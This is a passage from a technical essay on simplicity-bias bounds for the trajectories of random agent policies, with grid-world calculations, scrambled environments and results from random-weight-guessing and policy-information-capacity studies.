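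The general rule is just as short. The agent's action depends only on its cell, so once it re-enters a cell it has already visited, it repeats itself for the rest of the run. A trajectory that visits k distinct cells therefore reveals k entries of the table and nothing about the other 16 − k. Each of those entries had one chance in four of being what it was, so

P(τ) = 4^(−k).

Equivalently, 4^(16−k) policies produce the trajectory. "Up, forever" comes from 4^15 policies, just over a billion, which differ only in the actions they assign to cells the agent never visits.

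This merging of policies is well known in reinforcement-learning theory. *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) points out that changing what a policy does in a state it never reaches doesn't change its visit counts. *Linear programming for finite-horizon vector-valued Markov decision processes* (2025) treats policies that differ only at unreachable states as equivalent, which leaves fewer policies to search. *Matching Multiple Experts* (2026) proves the converse, that if two policies take every action in every state equally often, they visit the same states and act identically there. So two policies on the grid share a trajectory exactly when they agree on every cell in it.

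To find how many policies get further, we count paths. A policy visits at least k cells exactly when its first k − 1 moves never hit a wall or return to an earlier cell. If c such paths start in the corner, the share of policies that visit at least k cells is c/4^(k−1). For zero to six moves, the number of paths is 1, 2, 4, 10, 22, 48 and 80. So 10/64 of policies, about 16%, visit at least four cells, and 80/4,096, about 2%, visit at least seven. Adding up the shares for every k gives the mean number of cells visited, about 2.1. *Number of Greek-key tours on a 4 X n board*, in the On-Line Encyclopedia of Integer Sequences (OEIS), lists 52 paths that start in a corner and cover the whole grid. The move in the last cell can be any of the four, so only 52 × 4 = 208 of the 4.3 billion policies visit every cell.

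These trajectories have a strong simplicity bias. The grid takes very little to describe, and given the grid, k actions at two bits each specify a trajectory through k cells. Each additional cell adds two bits to the description and divides the trajectory's probability by four, so the slope of log probability against description length is −1, as in the original theorem. There are more trajectories at greater lengths (2, 4, 6, 18, 40 and 112 for one to six cells), but over this range their number grows less than fourfold with each added cell, so the total share of policies that produce trajectories of a given length falls as the length increases.

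### What the loop and the walls each do

Since all policies are equally likely, the bias must come from how the agent and the grid interact. Two features of that interaction matter, and we can remove them one at a time.

To remove the effect of the loop, give the agent a clock and a separate table for every step. Returning to a cell no longer means repeating an action, so each of the 100 actions is a fresh draw. Every trajectory then has the same probability, 4^(−100), and the bias has gone. (The sequence of cells, without the actions, would still be uneven, because bumping into either wall of a corner leaves the agent in the same place.)

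If we instead remove the walls by joining opposite edges of the grid, an agent that leaves on the right reappears on the left. The first move now always reaches a new cell, and only one of the four moves from there leads back. A quarter of policies therefore visit at most two cells, down from three quarters with walls. But P(τ) = 4^(−k) still holds. Each short trajectory is likelier than each long one because the agent falls into a loop, and walls make it do so sooner.

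Biologists have studied a similar mechanism. Greenbury and Ahnert (2015), in *The organization of biological sequences into constrained and unconstrained parts*, constructed an artificial 16-bit genome in which only the part up to the first "11" affects the organism. The bits after this stop signal can vary freely, so an organism whose coding part has l bits has a frequency of 2^(−l). Its robustness, the fraction of single mutations that change nothing, is 1 − l/16. The corresponding figure on the grid is 1 − k/16, so for an agent stuck in the corner, 15 of the 16 table entries can change without effect. The stop signal on the grid is the first return to a visited cell, which depends on the environment as well as the policy, whereas Greenbury and Ahnert wrote theirs into the genome. *Bias in the arrival of variation can dominate over natural selection* describes the same effect in biomorphs,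 the branching figures drawn by Richard Dawkins's evolution program. If a figure stops developing early, some of its genes are never used and can take any value.

### Scrambling the grid

Little can go wrong with the crude bound on the grid because the environment is simple. We can make the bound fail by keeping the cells, actions, start and policies but replacing the rules of movement with a random table. For each of the 64 combinations of a cell and an action, we draw the next cell at random from all 16, and then keep the table fixed. Naming a cell takes four bits, so the table takes 16 × 4 × 4 = 256 bits, and a random table almost never has a much shorter description. K(E) is therefore about 256 bits.

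A trajectory takes far fewer bits to describe than the environment. Each time the agent enters a new cell, we can record its action (two bits) and the next cell (four bits), stopping when the next cell is already on the list, since the rest is repetition. For k distinct cells this takes 6k bits, which is at most 96, or roughly 100 with brief instructions for reading the record. In the unconditional bound derived earlier, the exponent is −K(τ) + K(E) plus smaller terms. Since K(τ) is at most about 100 and K(E) is about 256, the exponent is at least about 156. (The horizon's description, K(H), is one of the smaller terms, but it also adds to K(τ), so it cancels.) The upper bound on the probability of any trajectory the agent could produce is therefore at least about 2^156. A bound of 1 or more is called vacuous because it excludes nothing.

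Scrambling the movements doesn't remove the bias. The derivation of P(τ) = 4^(−k) requires independent table entries and an agent that repeats its action when it returns to a cell, and both conditions still hold. The conditional bound also holds. Given the transition table, the k actions specify the trajectory, so K(τ|E) ≤ 2k + O(1). The bound 2^(−K(τ|E)+O(1)) is then no lower than about 4^(−k), the true probability. It can be much higher only if the actions have an unusually short description, which is improbable for a randomly drawn policy. Unlike the exact formula, the bound contains an unknown constant that matters for strings this short, so the agreement is best read as a statement about how the bound scales with k.

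A typical trajectory shares only about 20 bits with the 256-bit transition table. The trajectory's record of five cells takes about 30 bits, ten from the policy and twenty from the environment.

The scrambling flattens the slope of log probability against complexity from −1 to about −1/3, because a new cell now adds six bits to K(τ) instead of two but still divides the probability by four. An arbitrarily complex map could remove any connection between probability and complexity, as *Multiclass classification utilising an estimated algorithmic probability prior* (2022) warns, but a random transition table doesn't, because the agent still gets caught in a loop.

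It does get caught later. Averaged over all random tables, the agent's next cell is equally likely to be any of the 16. It leaves the start with probability 15/16 and then reaches a third cell with probability 14/16. The product is 82%, so on average only about 18% of policies visit at most two cells. The mean number of cells visited is

1 + 15/16 + (15 × 14)/16² + (15 × 14 × 13)/16³ + … ≈ 4.70.

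A script posted by masak in *What's the expected loop length of a randomly chosen mapping* gives 4.7043 for the exact sum and 4.6755 for a simulation with 10,000 trials. Individual tables can be quite far from the average. For instance, in about 77% of them, none of the four actions at the start leads back to the start, so no policy stays there.

| Distinct cells visited, k | Probability of each such trajectory | Share of policies, grid | Average share, scrambled |
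|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1/4 | 50.0% | 6.3% |
| 2 | 1/16 | 25.0% | 11.7% |
| 3 | 1/64 | 9.4% | 15.4% |
| 4 | 1/256 | 7.0% | 16.7% |
| 5 | 1/1,024 | 3.9% | 15.6% |
| 6 | 1/4,096 | 2.7% | 12.9% |
| 7 or more | at most 1/16,384 | 2.0% | 21.5% |

The second column is the same for both environments, but the shares differ. In the scrambled world, trajectories most often visit four cells because there are so many more ways to visit four, even though any given one-cell trajectory is 64 times as likely as any given four-cell one. Random classifiers showed the same tension between the probability of a single function and the number of similar functions.

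In larger scrambled worlds, an even smaller fraction of the policy matters. Leckey and Wormald (2018), in *A limit theorem for the six-length of random functional graphs*, studied how far one can follow a random mapping before returning to a point already visited. (The path is a tail leading into a loop, like the digit 6.) For a uniformly random mapping of N points, their formula gives a mean of about √(πN/2). For 16 cells this is 5.0, which is slightly too high because the formula is for large N. For a million cells it is about 1,250, so a typical random policy would use about one in 800 of its table entries.

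### A simple policy with no advantage

The policy "always go right" takes three words to describe, but in this example it has the same probability as every other policy, one in 4.3 billion. Its trajectory on the original grid, which runs along the top row and then pushes against the wall, has a probability of 1/256, because 4^12 (about 16.8 million) policies produce it. Only one of those policies also goes right in all twelve other cells. Other trajectories that visit four cells, such as circling the four nearest the corner, are just as likely.

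On a grid 100 cells wide, the same policy would visit 100 cells in 100 steps, and its trajectory would have a probability of 4^(−100) even though it can be described in only a few bits. The bound allows this because it does not require simple outputs to be likely.

A neural policy would give different results, because a network's parameters affect many table entries at once. Mingard, Skalse and colleagues (2019), in *Neural networks are a priori biased towards Boolean functions with low entropy*, analyzed the perceptron, a one-layer network that outputs 1 if a weighted sum of its inputs is positive and 0 otherwise. They proved that if each weight is as likely to be positive as negative, a random perceptron with n binary inputs and no threshold term outputs 0 for every input with probability 2^(−n). This requires every weight to be negative, which is as likely as n coin flips all coming up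 tails.

Four bits label the 16 cells. With only two actions, a perceptron would choose action 0 everywhere with probability 1/16, compared with 1/65,536 for a random table. Our extension to four actions uses two independent perceptrons, one for each bit of the action, with 00 meaning "right". "Always go right" then has a probability of 1/256, compared with one in 4.3 billion for a random table.

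In a network this small, it matters which output stands for which action. A perceptron without a threshold always outputs 0 when all its inputs are 0, so "always go left" would be impossible if 11 meant "left". But the bias toward lopsided functions also appears in other designs. In the same paper, adding a threshold term strengthened it, and so did adding layers. Mingard and colleagues proved the effect of adding layers for very wide networks.

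Neural policies can also favor regular paths. *Exploration Behavior of Untrained Policies* (Adamczyk, 2025) showed that untrained networks choose similar actions in nearby states, so an agent in a continuous space at first moves in a nearly straight line. The proof assumes short moves and smooth dynamics, and the scrambled grid has neither. There, the two perceptrons would still choose "always go right" once in 256 draws, but the agent would jump around the grid in no visible order, visiting 4.7 cells on average before repeating itself.

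## When the environment makes the bound say nothing

On the scrambled grid, a 256-bit transition table pushed the crude bound above 1 for every trajectory, even though each short trajectory was still far likelier than each long one. The same can happen in other environments, because the crude bound permits a probability of 1 or more whenever

K(τ) ≤ K(f) + K(E) + K(H) + K(n) + O(1).

This is the vacuity condition, which we derive here from the bound on P(τ). The bound is vacuous for any trajectory that takes no more bits to describe than the map that produced it. Very simple trajectories meet this condition in every environment, which is harmless because the bound is meant to limit only complex outputs. But if even the most complex trajectories an agent could produce meet it, the bound excludes nothing.

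A vacuous bound is not evidence that simplicity bias is absent. The agent's behavior may still be biased toward simplicity for reasons the bound doesn't capture.

Substituting K(τ) = K(τ|E) + I(E:τ) shows what it takes to escape the condition. The crude bound excludes something only if

K(τ|E) > K(E) − I(E:τ) + K(f) + K(H) + K(n) + O(1).

The difference K(E) − I(E:τ) is the information in the environment's description that is not contained in the trajectory. For the robot that visits two of a hundred furnished rooms, this difference is about 49,000 bits. If the robot can move in four directions, each patternless move takes two bits to describe, so the robot would have to make more than 24,500 such moves inside those two rooms before the crude bound put any limit on its path.

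### Random matrices and biological clocks

Nobody appears to have measured where the bound stops working for agents. The closest published test is in a 2018 paper by Dingle and colleagues, who filled a 32 × 32 matrix with entries chosen at random from +1 and −1. Their map multiplies a 32-bit input by the matrix and converts each of the 32 results to 1 if it is zero or more, and to 0 otherwise. They ran a billion of the four billion possible inputs. Over half of these inputs mapped to fewer than 0.1% of the outputs, so the map was strongly biased, but the common outputs were no simpler than the rare ones.

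If a row of the matrix has 20 entries of +1 and 12 of −1, its output bit is 1 for about 94% of inputs. The most common outputs therefore tend to match the list of which rows contain more +1s than −1s, and that list has no pattern because the matrix has none. By our count, the matrix takes 1,024 bits to describe and an output takes about 32, so the crude bound on an output's probability is about 2^990, far above 1.

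An environment could do the same to an agent. For example, a raft with a weak motor on a river full of rocks would follow the current under most steering policies, and its most common path would be as irregular as the riverbed. Random parameters would then strongly favor certain trajectories, but those trajectories would not be simple.

However, the matrix map is only loosely comparable to an agent. The map applies the matrix once, and every entry can affect the output. An agent usually encounters only part of its environment, and its action at one step changes what it encounters at the next. The matrix map also has as many possible outputs as inputs, while a neural policy usually has far more parameter settings than possible trajectories.

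Dingle and colleagues also varied the complexity of the map. They generated 25,000 circulant matrices of size 20 × 20, in which each row is the row above shifted by one place, so the first row determines the whole matrix. For each matrix, they divided the average complexity of all its outputs by the average complexity of the outputs that random inputs produced. A ratio well above one means that random inputs favor simple outputs. Only matrices with very simple first rows had such a ratio.

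A first row and an output each hold at most 20 bits. The simplicity bias therefore faded by the time the map's description was as long as a typical output's, which roughly matches the vacuity condition. But at 20 bits the unknown constants are as large as the quantities themselves, and Dingle and colleagues wrote that a general theory of this crossover was still missing. The method would be easy to apply to agents. An experimenter could start with an empty grid, add random walls a few at a time, and record when simple trajectories stop being the common ones.

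The model of the daily biological clock gave the opposite result from the random matrix. It is the closer parallel to an agent because it maps parameters to a trajectory. Each of its 15 parameters could take eight values, from 0.25 to 2 times its original value, which gives about 3 × 10^13 inputs. A million inputs were drawn at random, and each resulting curve was recorded as 50 bits. Half of the inputs mapped to about 2% of the outputs, and the bound, with a predicted slope of 0.31, fitted well.

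The clock's nine coupled equations and the original values of its 15 constants surely take more than 50 bits to write down. The crude bound is therefore vacuous for the clock too, and the shortness of the equations does not explain why the clock obeys it. A larger model is a stronger example. In *Symmetry and simplicity spontaneously emerge from the algorithmic nature of evolution*, Johnston, Dingle and colleagues (2022) studied how yeast cells time their division, using 60 differential equations with 156 parameters. They drew five million random parameter settings, took one full oscillation from each run and reduced it to 50 bits. Simple curves were again exponentially more common, and the curve of real yeast was among the simplest and most common.

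We estimate that the yeast model takes well over a thousand bits to describe, about as many as the random matrix. Both maps are far more complex than their outputs, yet only the yeast model favors simple outputs. Dingle and colleagues' formal argument distinguishes the maps by how they grow as the outputs get longer. A fixed set of equations stays the same size, while an n × n matrix grows as n². At the sizes they measured, the difference is better explained by how much information each map shares with its outputs. The entries of the matrix determine each output bit directly, while the constants of the yeast model shape a smooth curve that rises and falls, and very little of their detail survives in the output.

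This suggests that an environment with smooth dynamics can preserve simplicity bias even if its description is long, while one full of arbitrary detail may not. But the biological models have no policy that observes the state and chooses what to do next. Their parameters are the rates of chemical reactions. The way the outputs were recorded also contributes to the bias, because Johnston and colleagues stretched or shrank every oscillation to the same length, so curves that differed only in timing became the same output.

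Short rules don't guarantee simplicity bias either. In *Exploring simplicity bias in 1D dynamical systems*, the logistic, Gauss and sine maps showed it, but the tent and Bernoulli maps, which are just as short, did not.

### Longer episodes do not rescue the bound

Since the bound works best for complex outputs, one might hope to escape vacuity by running the agent for longer. In a deterministic environment with a deterministic policy this fails. Anyone who has the policy, the environment and the number of steps can regenerate the whole run, so

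K(τ) ≤ K(π) + K(E) + K(H) + O(1).

This is our version of an inequality that *Exploring simplicity bias in 1D dynamical systems* uses for the logistic map, where the length of the run adds only about log₂ of the number of steps. Going from a thousand steps to a million makes the record a thousand times as long but adds only about ten bits to this limit on K(τ). Those ten bits don't affect whether the bound is vacuous, because K(H) appears on both sides of the vacuity condition and cancels.

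After the cancellation, only K(π) remains, where π is the simplest policy that produces the trajectory. The crude bound therefore can't fall much below 2^(−K(π)), however long the episode. A longer run can still reveal more of a complicated policy as the agent reaches new situations, but each new situation also adds details of the environment to the trajectory, which K(E) already includes. On the sixteen-cell grid, the agent starts to repeat itself within sixteen steps, and after that a longer run reveals nothing more about the policy.

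Suppose an agent plays a coin-tossing game and always calls heads. After a thousand tosses, its record of wins and losses almost certainly has a complexity of about a thousand bits, and the complexity keeps growing with every toss. If the coin's results are part of the environment, K(E) grows just as fast and the bound stays vacuous. If they count as inputs, the map's description hardly grows, and the bound correctly limits any particular record to a probability of about 2^(−1,000). But the record is improbable because the coin is random, even though the agent's policy is about as simple as a policy can be.

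### Pseudorandom levels

Many games build their levels with a program that turns a short number, the seed, into a layout. Such a generator can make the estimated bound false, which is worse than making it vacuous.

Suppose a program of a few thousand bits uses a 32-bit seed to set each cell of a 100 × 100 grid to wall or floor. The layout's true complexity is at most the length of the program plus the seed, but a compressor finds no pattern and assigns it about 10,000 bits. An agent with the rule "keep the wall on your left" then walks past 300 cells of this level. The compressor may assign the trajectory about 300 bits, so the practical bound with its default constants would limit the trajectory's probability to 2^(−300). If one random network in a thousand follows the left-hand wall, the true probability is about 2^(−10). A researcher could raise the bound by fitting b to the data, but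 a bound high enough to hold for this trajectory would be far too high to exclude any other.

The logistic map can also produce such strings. *Exploring simplicity bias in 1D dynamical systems* points out that with μ = 4 and a starting value of 1/3, a few bits specify the whole sequence, yet Lempel–Ziv compression can't shorten it. These cases were too rare to spoil the results, because most starting values are long, random decimals, so most outputs that looked complicated were complicated. A level generator, by contrast, makes every level from a short seed, so even the levels that look complicated have short descriptions.

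Better compressors are unlikely to solve this. Generators of cryptographic quality stretch a seed of k bits into a much longer string of n bits. Finzi, Qiu and colleagues (2026) prove in *From Entropy to Epiplexity* that any model that runs in a reasonable time (formally, polynomial time) needs nearly n bits on average to encode that string, even though the seed and a short program determine it. Restricting Kolmogorov complexity to fast programs doesn't help either, because the generator itself is fast, and the hard part is finding the program and seed from the output. Such generators exist only if certain problems are as hard as cryptographers believe, but practical systems already rely on them. Finzi and colleagues give the example of JAX, a machine learning library that makes random numbers by encrypting 1, 2, 3 and so on, with the seed as the key. Many games use weaker generators that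 an expert could crack, but a general-purpose compressor will not.

The recording format can cause the same problem without any generator. *Multiclass classification utilising an estimated algorithmic probability prior* notes that encrypting a simple pattern makes it look incompressible. An experimenter who logs scrambled state codes instead of positions would therefore measure high complexity for even the simplest behavior.

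### When only a few outcomes matter

A question about an agent's goal often has only two or three possible answers. Suppose an agent is trained on a platform game in which the coin always lies against the right-hand wall. A tester then moves the coin and watches whether the agent goes to the coin or to the wall. Ideally, we could use the bound to predict which is more likely.

The bound is almost uninformative when there are so few outcomes. According to Dingle and colleagues, the practical bound is lowest for the most complex output, where it is about one divided by the number of outputs. With two outcomes that is one half, so even if we knew the constants perfectly, we could conclude only that the more complex outcome happens at most about half of the time.

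Deciding which outcome is more complex is also hard. "Go to the coin" and "go to the wall" differ by a few bits at most, and the choice of description language can easily change or reverse that difference. For example, in *Ludii*, Piette, Soemers and colleagues (2019) counted the symbols needed to write the rules of various games in their own language, Ludii, and in an older one, GDL. In GDL, Connect 4 takes 751 symbols and Breakthrough, a race to the opponent's home row, takes 670. In Ludii, Connect 4 takes 29 and Breakthrough 72. (Ludii files often include optional variants, which inflates some of the counts.) So Connect 4 is more complex than Breakthrough in GDL but simpler in Ludii. In theory, any two languages disagree by at most a constant, but here that constant is larger than the difference we want to measure.

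Complexity can still predict probabilities when there are few possible outcomes. In *Multiclass classification utilising an estimated algorithmic probability prior*, the outputs were 17 coarse shapes of 100-letter RNA molecules, such as two loops inside a larger stem. Predictions from complexity alone, with the default constants, had a correlation of 0.74 with the true probabilities. But the shapes were strings of brackets, which gives them a natural scale from simple to complex that a coin and a wall lack.

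Guessing only that the simpler outcome is more probable avoids the constants. Across the four maps that Alaskandarani and Dingle studied, this guess was right for 63% to 80% of pairs picked from the list of outputs, which is how the tester picked the coin and the wall. But individual errors can be huge. In their economic data, a steady rise and a single dip in the middle of a high stretch had the same estimated complexity, yet the rise was about a thousand times as common. Many ordinary processes produce steady growth, and few produce one isolated dip. How easily a network detects a coin or runs along a floor may matter in the same way for the agent, and the complexity of the outcome doesn't capture that.

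Adding up the limits for single trajectories doesn't work either. Suppose a trillion (about 2^40) different trajectories end at the coin, and the bound limits the probability of each to 2^(−30). Each limit is strict, but together they add up to 2^10, which is vacuous because a probability can't exceed 1.

### Why rankings can fail too

Dingle and colleagues suggest ranking outputs by complexity alone when a and b are hard to estimate. This assumes that the map contributes about equally to each output, which may not be true in a complex environment.

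Suppose one robot in the furnished building paces up and down a bare corridor with irregular pauses. Its trajectory has a complexity of 60 bits, 5 of which come from the building. A second robot follows the walls through several rooms, going around every cupboard. Its trajectory has a complexity of 100 bits, 90 of which come from the building. Based on K(τ) alone, we would expect the first trajectory to be more common. The conditional bound uses only the bits that don't come from the building, 55 for the first trajectory and 10 for the second, so its limit is higher for the second by a factor of 2^45, or about 35 trillion. Random networks usually produce trajectories whose probability is near the conditional limit, so a sample of these networks would most likely produce the second type of trajectory far more often.

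The bounds on two outputs swap order whenever the difference in the information they share with the environment is greater than the difference in their complexity. The ranking held on the scrambled grid because the environment supplied the same proportion of the description for each new cell. It disappears in the random matrix map, where the most common outputs are the ones that copy the most from the matrix.

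### From board games to web agents

How much of this matters depends on the setting. The table gives our own rough estimates. They could easily be wrong by a factor of several, but most of the gaps are too large for such an error to matter.

| Setting | Description of the environment | Record of one run | Crude bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chess, rules only | About 5,500 bits | At most about 960 bits for 80 moves | Vacuous |
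| Generated levels | A few thousand bits of code and a 32-bit seed | Hundreds or thousands of bits, as a compressor counts them | Usually vacuous, and compression misleads |
| Physics simulator | Over 1,000 bits for a small one, millions for a full engine | Depends on how precisely one records it | Usually vacuous |
| Language model, text only | The prompt and a few more bits | Up to 17 bits per token | Can exclude long, irregular replies |
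| Language-model agent with web access and users | No practical limit | Perhaps millions of bits, mostly from web pages | Vacuous |

Board games have unusually compact rules. *An Overview of the Ludii General Game System* (2019) reports that each game's description fits into a QR code, which holds at most about three kilobytes. Chess takes 548 symbols in Ludii, or about 5,500 bits at ten bits per symbol. In GDL, which defines even the board from scratch, it takes 4,392 symbols. A chess move needs at most about twelve bits, six for the starting square and six for the destination, so a game of 80 moves takes about 960 bits, far fewer than its rules take. Even chess is therefore too complex for the crude bound. Gomoku (five in a row) might be simple enough. Its rules take 32 symbols, or about 320 bits, and the agent's own moves could carry about 720 bits in a game that fills all 225 points.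 That leaves about 400 bits for the opponent, the network's architecture and the unknown constants, including whatever part of Ludii's own code the rules depend on.

The opponent is often the largest part of a board game's environment, but it can have a much shorter description than its size suggests. AlphaZero, the DeepMind program that taught itself chess and Go, learned from only the rules and a training algorithm, both of which Finzi and colleagues point out are simple to describe. If the training run took its random numbers from a seed, the rules, the algorithm and the seed together determine every parameter of the finished network. AlphaZero would therefore add little to K(E) as an opponent, although a compressor would need many millions of bits to store its parameters.

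If each run generates its level from a fresh 32-bit seed, the seed becomes an input. Whatever the policy does, a trajectory that identifies its level is then about four billion times rarer than it would be if every policy faced that same level. As with the coin tosses, this rarity is not evidence about the network.

A physics simulator has a long description, but the yeast model suggests that much of it may not affect a coarse record. Noise and the method of recording may matter more than the length of the code. Hamzi and Dingle found that the noisy logistic map shows simplicity bias only at intermediate noise levels. With too little noise, the system settles down and nearly every recorded string is the same, and with too much, all strings become about equally common. The recording threshold can determine which of these happens. They recorded a 1 for values of at least one half, so small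 disturbances leave a string of zeros when the system settles at 0.33 but produce almost random bits when it settles at exactly 0.5. The same could happen in a robot's log that records only whether a foot is touching the ground, if the foot hovers just above it.

Text generation is the most favorable setting for the bound. A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and researchers who train it by reinforcement learning treat each token as an action. The state is the prompt plus everything written so far. As *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* (2026) explains, the next state is the old one with the new token added, so all the randomness is in the policy. K(E) is then little more than the complexity of the prompt. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) gives a vocabulary of 32,000 to 128,000 tokens, so each choice takes 15 to 17 bits. A 500-token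 reply could contain up to about 8,500 bits, while a 50-token prompt contains at most about 850. A reply in ordinary prose needs fewer bits than this, but often still more than a short prompt.

The prompt is also an environment, and it can be compressed, so the method the biologists used on molecular shapes can estimate how much information the reply adds to the prompt. A compressor will still count as new anything in the reply that was derived from the prompt by reasoning.

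Sampling complicates this somewhat. Language models usually choose each token at random according to the probabilities they assign, so an untrained one can produce gibberish of almost maximal complexity. The random choices make any particular piece of gibberish improbable, just as the coin did for the agent that always called heads. An experimenter can isolate the effect of the parameters by having the model always pick its most probable token. *From Reasoning to Agentic* (2026) adds that the simple account of the next state assumes a fixed model, tokenizer (the program that splits text into tokens) and decoding method. Changing any of these between runs changes the map.

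The advantages of text disappear when an agent uses tools and interacts with users. *From Reasoning to Agentic* describes such an agent's environment as responding at random, depending on how tools run and the state of web pages. *The Landscape of Agentic Reinforcement Learning for LLMs* (2025) similarly contrasts traditional fine-tuning on human preferences, where the episode ends after one response and the environment does nothing, with an agent that acts over many steps in a changing world. K(E) now includes the complexity of websites, the software behind them and the people who answer the agent's messages, and nobody could give it a useful upper bound.

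Suppose an agent sees only a small part of its environment: it opens 30 pages that compress to 50,000 bits each, and its own clicks and messages come to 5,000 bits. The trajectory would compress to about 1.5 million bits, almost all of them from text other people wrote. Its conditional complexity given the environment is at most about 5,000 bits, and much less if a simple rule such as "open the first search result" explains most of the clicks.

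A researcher also can't measure P(τ) on the live web, because that requires running many networks in the same environment, and web pages and users' answers change between runs. A frozen copy of the websites with a scripted user would solve this. It would also make the environment deterministic, so the conditional bound and the action-sequence result would apply again. But the measured probabilities would hold only for that copy, as with a fixed set of random draws.

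## What has been measured on random and trained controllers

Researchers have often run randomly drawn networks as policies, mostly to measure how hard a task is. They record the return and discard the trajectory, so their experiments don't test the simplicity-bias bound directly, but they do show how often random parameters produce useful behavior. Work on trained controllers shows how far training moves them from that starting point.

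### Guessing the weights

Random weight guessing means drawing every weight of a network at random, running the network as a policy without training it, and recording its score. *Analyzing Reinforcement Learning Benchmarks with Random Weight Guessing* (Oller, Glasmachers and Cuccu, 2020) applied this method to five small control tasks from OpenAI Gym, a standard collection of test environments. The networks had no hidden layer, one hidden layer of four units, or two such layers. For each architecture, the researchers drew 10,000 networks and ran each for 20 episodes, because the start state varies.

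In CartPole, the agent pushes a cart left or right to keep a pole balanced on it. The agent earns one point per step, up to 200, and solves the task if it averages at least 195. Over 3% of the random networks without a hidden layer solved it, so finding a working controller takes about thirty random guesses on average.

Such a network has eight weights, four for each action, but it takes whichever action scores higher, so only the differences between the two sets matter. Its whole policy is "push right if a weighted sum of the cart's position and speed and the pole's angle and turning speed is positive". A workable rule has to push the cart toward the side where the pole is falling. That depends mostly on the signs of the two pole weights, and a quarter of random controllers get both right. One success in thirty is then not very surprising. (This explanation is ours.)

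The result therefore provides little evidence about simplicity bias, because a network without a hidden layer can't compute a complicated policy. Its success shows that a simple policy solves CartPole, but not that random networks favor simple policies over complex ones they could also compute.

MountainCar is much harder for random networks. The agent has to rock an underpowered car back and forth to climb out of a valley, and it loses a point for every step, down to a minimum score of −200. A score of −110 counts as solving the task. The best random network of any architecture averaged −120.2, and most scored at or near the minimum. The table gives the results for networks with two hidden layers.

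| Task | Solved score | Best network, no bias units | 99.9th percentile, no bias units | 99.9th percentile, with bias units |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CartPole | 195 | 200.0 | 200.0 | 200.0 |
| Acrobot | −60 | −76.0 | −81.4 | −81.5 |
| Pendulum | −140 | −635.3 | −939.5 | −969.3 |
| MountainCar | −110 | −123.3 | −149.2 | −200.0 |
| MountainCar, continuous actions | 90 | 96.1 | 73.5 | 0.0 |

A bias unit adds a constant to a neuron's input, so the neuron can favor one output whatever the agent observes. Oller and colleagues were surprised to find that random networks generally did better without bias units. The effect was small in three of the tasks and large in both versions of MountainCar. In the ordinary version, at least 99.9% of the networks with bias units got the minimum score.

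Work on classifiers by Mingard, Skalse and colleagues suggests a reason. They found that a threshold term, which acts as a bias unit, strengthened a random network's tendency to give the same answer to most inputs. An agent with this tendency repeats one action, and a car that always pushes the same way never leaves the valley. Nobody appears to have tested this explanation. If it is right, a stronger bias toward simple policies makes random networks worse at MountainCar.

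The shape of the score distribution differed greatly between tasks but hardly changed with the architecture, because most random networks of any size do badly. Drawing the weights from a uniform distribution instead of a normal one also made almost no difference. Architecture mattered only among the best networks. For example, in the continuous version of MountainCar, no network without a hidden layer scored above zero. All the networks were tiny, so these results may not carry over to large ones.

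The start state also affected performance. In CartPole, networks with middling average scores tended to succeed from some start states and fail from others, and some networks with low average scores still produced perfect episodes. Since the start state is part of the environment, how good a policy was depended in effect on which environment it was run in.

### How much the parameters determine the return

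Furuta, Matsushima and colleagues (2021), in *Policy Information Capacity*, turned this kind of experiment into a single number for each task. Policy information capacity is the mutual information between the parameters Θ and the return R, meaning the number of bits that one reveals about the other:

I(R;Θ) = h(R) − E[h(R|Θ=θ)].

Here h is Shannon entropy, which measures how unpredictable a quantity is. The first term measures how much returns vary across all random networks and episodes, and the second measures how much a single network's returns vary across episodes, on average. The capacity is high when different networks earn different returns and each network's return changes little between episodes, and it is zero when returns depend only on chance.

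A variant, policy-optimal information capacity, replaces the return with a yes-or-no variable for whether the episode was optimal. An episode with return r counts as optimal with probability exp((r − r_max)/η), where r_max is the best possible return and η controls how quickly the probability falls as r drops below r_max.

In a toy problem with five states and two actions, Furuta and colleagues found that the capacity fell from 0.087 to 0.064 to 0.050 as they moved the reward from one to two to three steps from the start. They then studied twelve standard tasks, including the five above and several simulated walking robots. For each task, they drew 1,000 parameter settings for each of 56 policy network variants and ran 1,000 episodes per setting, for a total of 56 million episodes per task.

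Two scores measure how solvable each task is. One averages the returns that many different training algorithms reach, and the other averages the returns of random networks. Policy-optimal information capacity had a correlation of 0.807 with the score from trained agents. Policy information capacity correlated less strongly with that score. Its correlation with the score from random networks was 0.401, which could easily be chance with only twelve tasks.

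The two scores themselves had a correlation of 0.139, so the average performance of random networks is a weak predictor of how well trained ones will do. The optimality variable may predict trained performance better because it gives most of the weight to the highest returns, and so depends more on the best random networks than on typical ones.

Later tests by Nkhumise, Talamali and Gilra (2026), in *Issues with Measuring Task Complexity via Random Policies in Robotic Tasks*, were less favorable. They used simulated robot arms that have to reach a target. Policy information capacity rated a two-joint arm as easier to control than a one-joint arm, although it is harder. Policy-optimal information capacity rated a task as easier when the arm got credit only for reaching the target than when it also got credit for coming closer, although agents usually find the task easier with the extra credit.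 Nkhumise and colleagues suspect that guessing parameters at random works badly when good ones are very rare.

The comparison of reward rules shows a more basic limitation. The measure can change when behavior doesn't, so it can't be a measure of behavior. If episodes end at the same point, a random network moves the arm in exactly the same way under both rules, because it doesn't observe the reward. Every trajectory then has the same probability under both rules, and only the scoring differs.

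The estimate can also be too high. Furuta and colleagues sorted returns into 100,000 bins but ran only 1,000 episodes per network, so the measured entropy of a single network's returns cannot exceed about 10 bits, while that of the pooled returns can reach about 16.6. We calculate that if returns depended only on chance and were spread evenly over the bins, the estimated capacity would be about 6.6 bits, even though the true value would be zero. Tasks with only a few possible scores, such as CartPole, don't have this problem.

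### From returns to trajectories

Even so, the exact capacity puts a lower limit on the average complexity of trajectories. The following argument is derived here for deterministic policies in a deterministic environment. The conditional bound states that K(τ|E) ≤ −log₂P(τ) + O(1). The average of −log₂P(τ) over random networks is the entropy h(τ), so the average of K(τ|E) is at most h(τ) + O(1). It also can't be less than h(τ), because Shannon proved that no code of this kind has an average length below the entropy. The return is computed from the trajectory, so h(R) ≤ h(τ). And since a given network always earns the same return, the capacity is simply h(R). Altogether,

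I(R;Θ) ≤ h(τ) ≤ average K(τ|E) ≤ h(τ) + O(1).

If the start state is random, the same holds when we supply the start state along with E.

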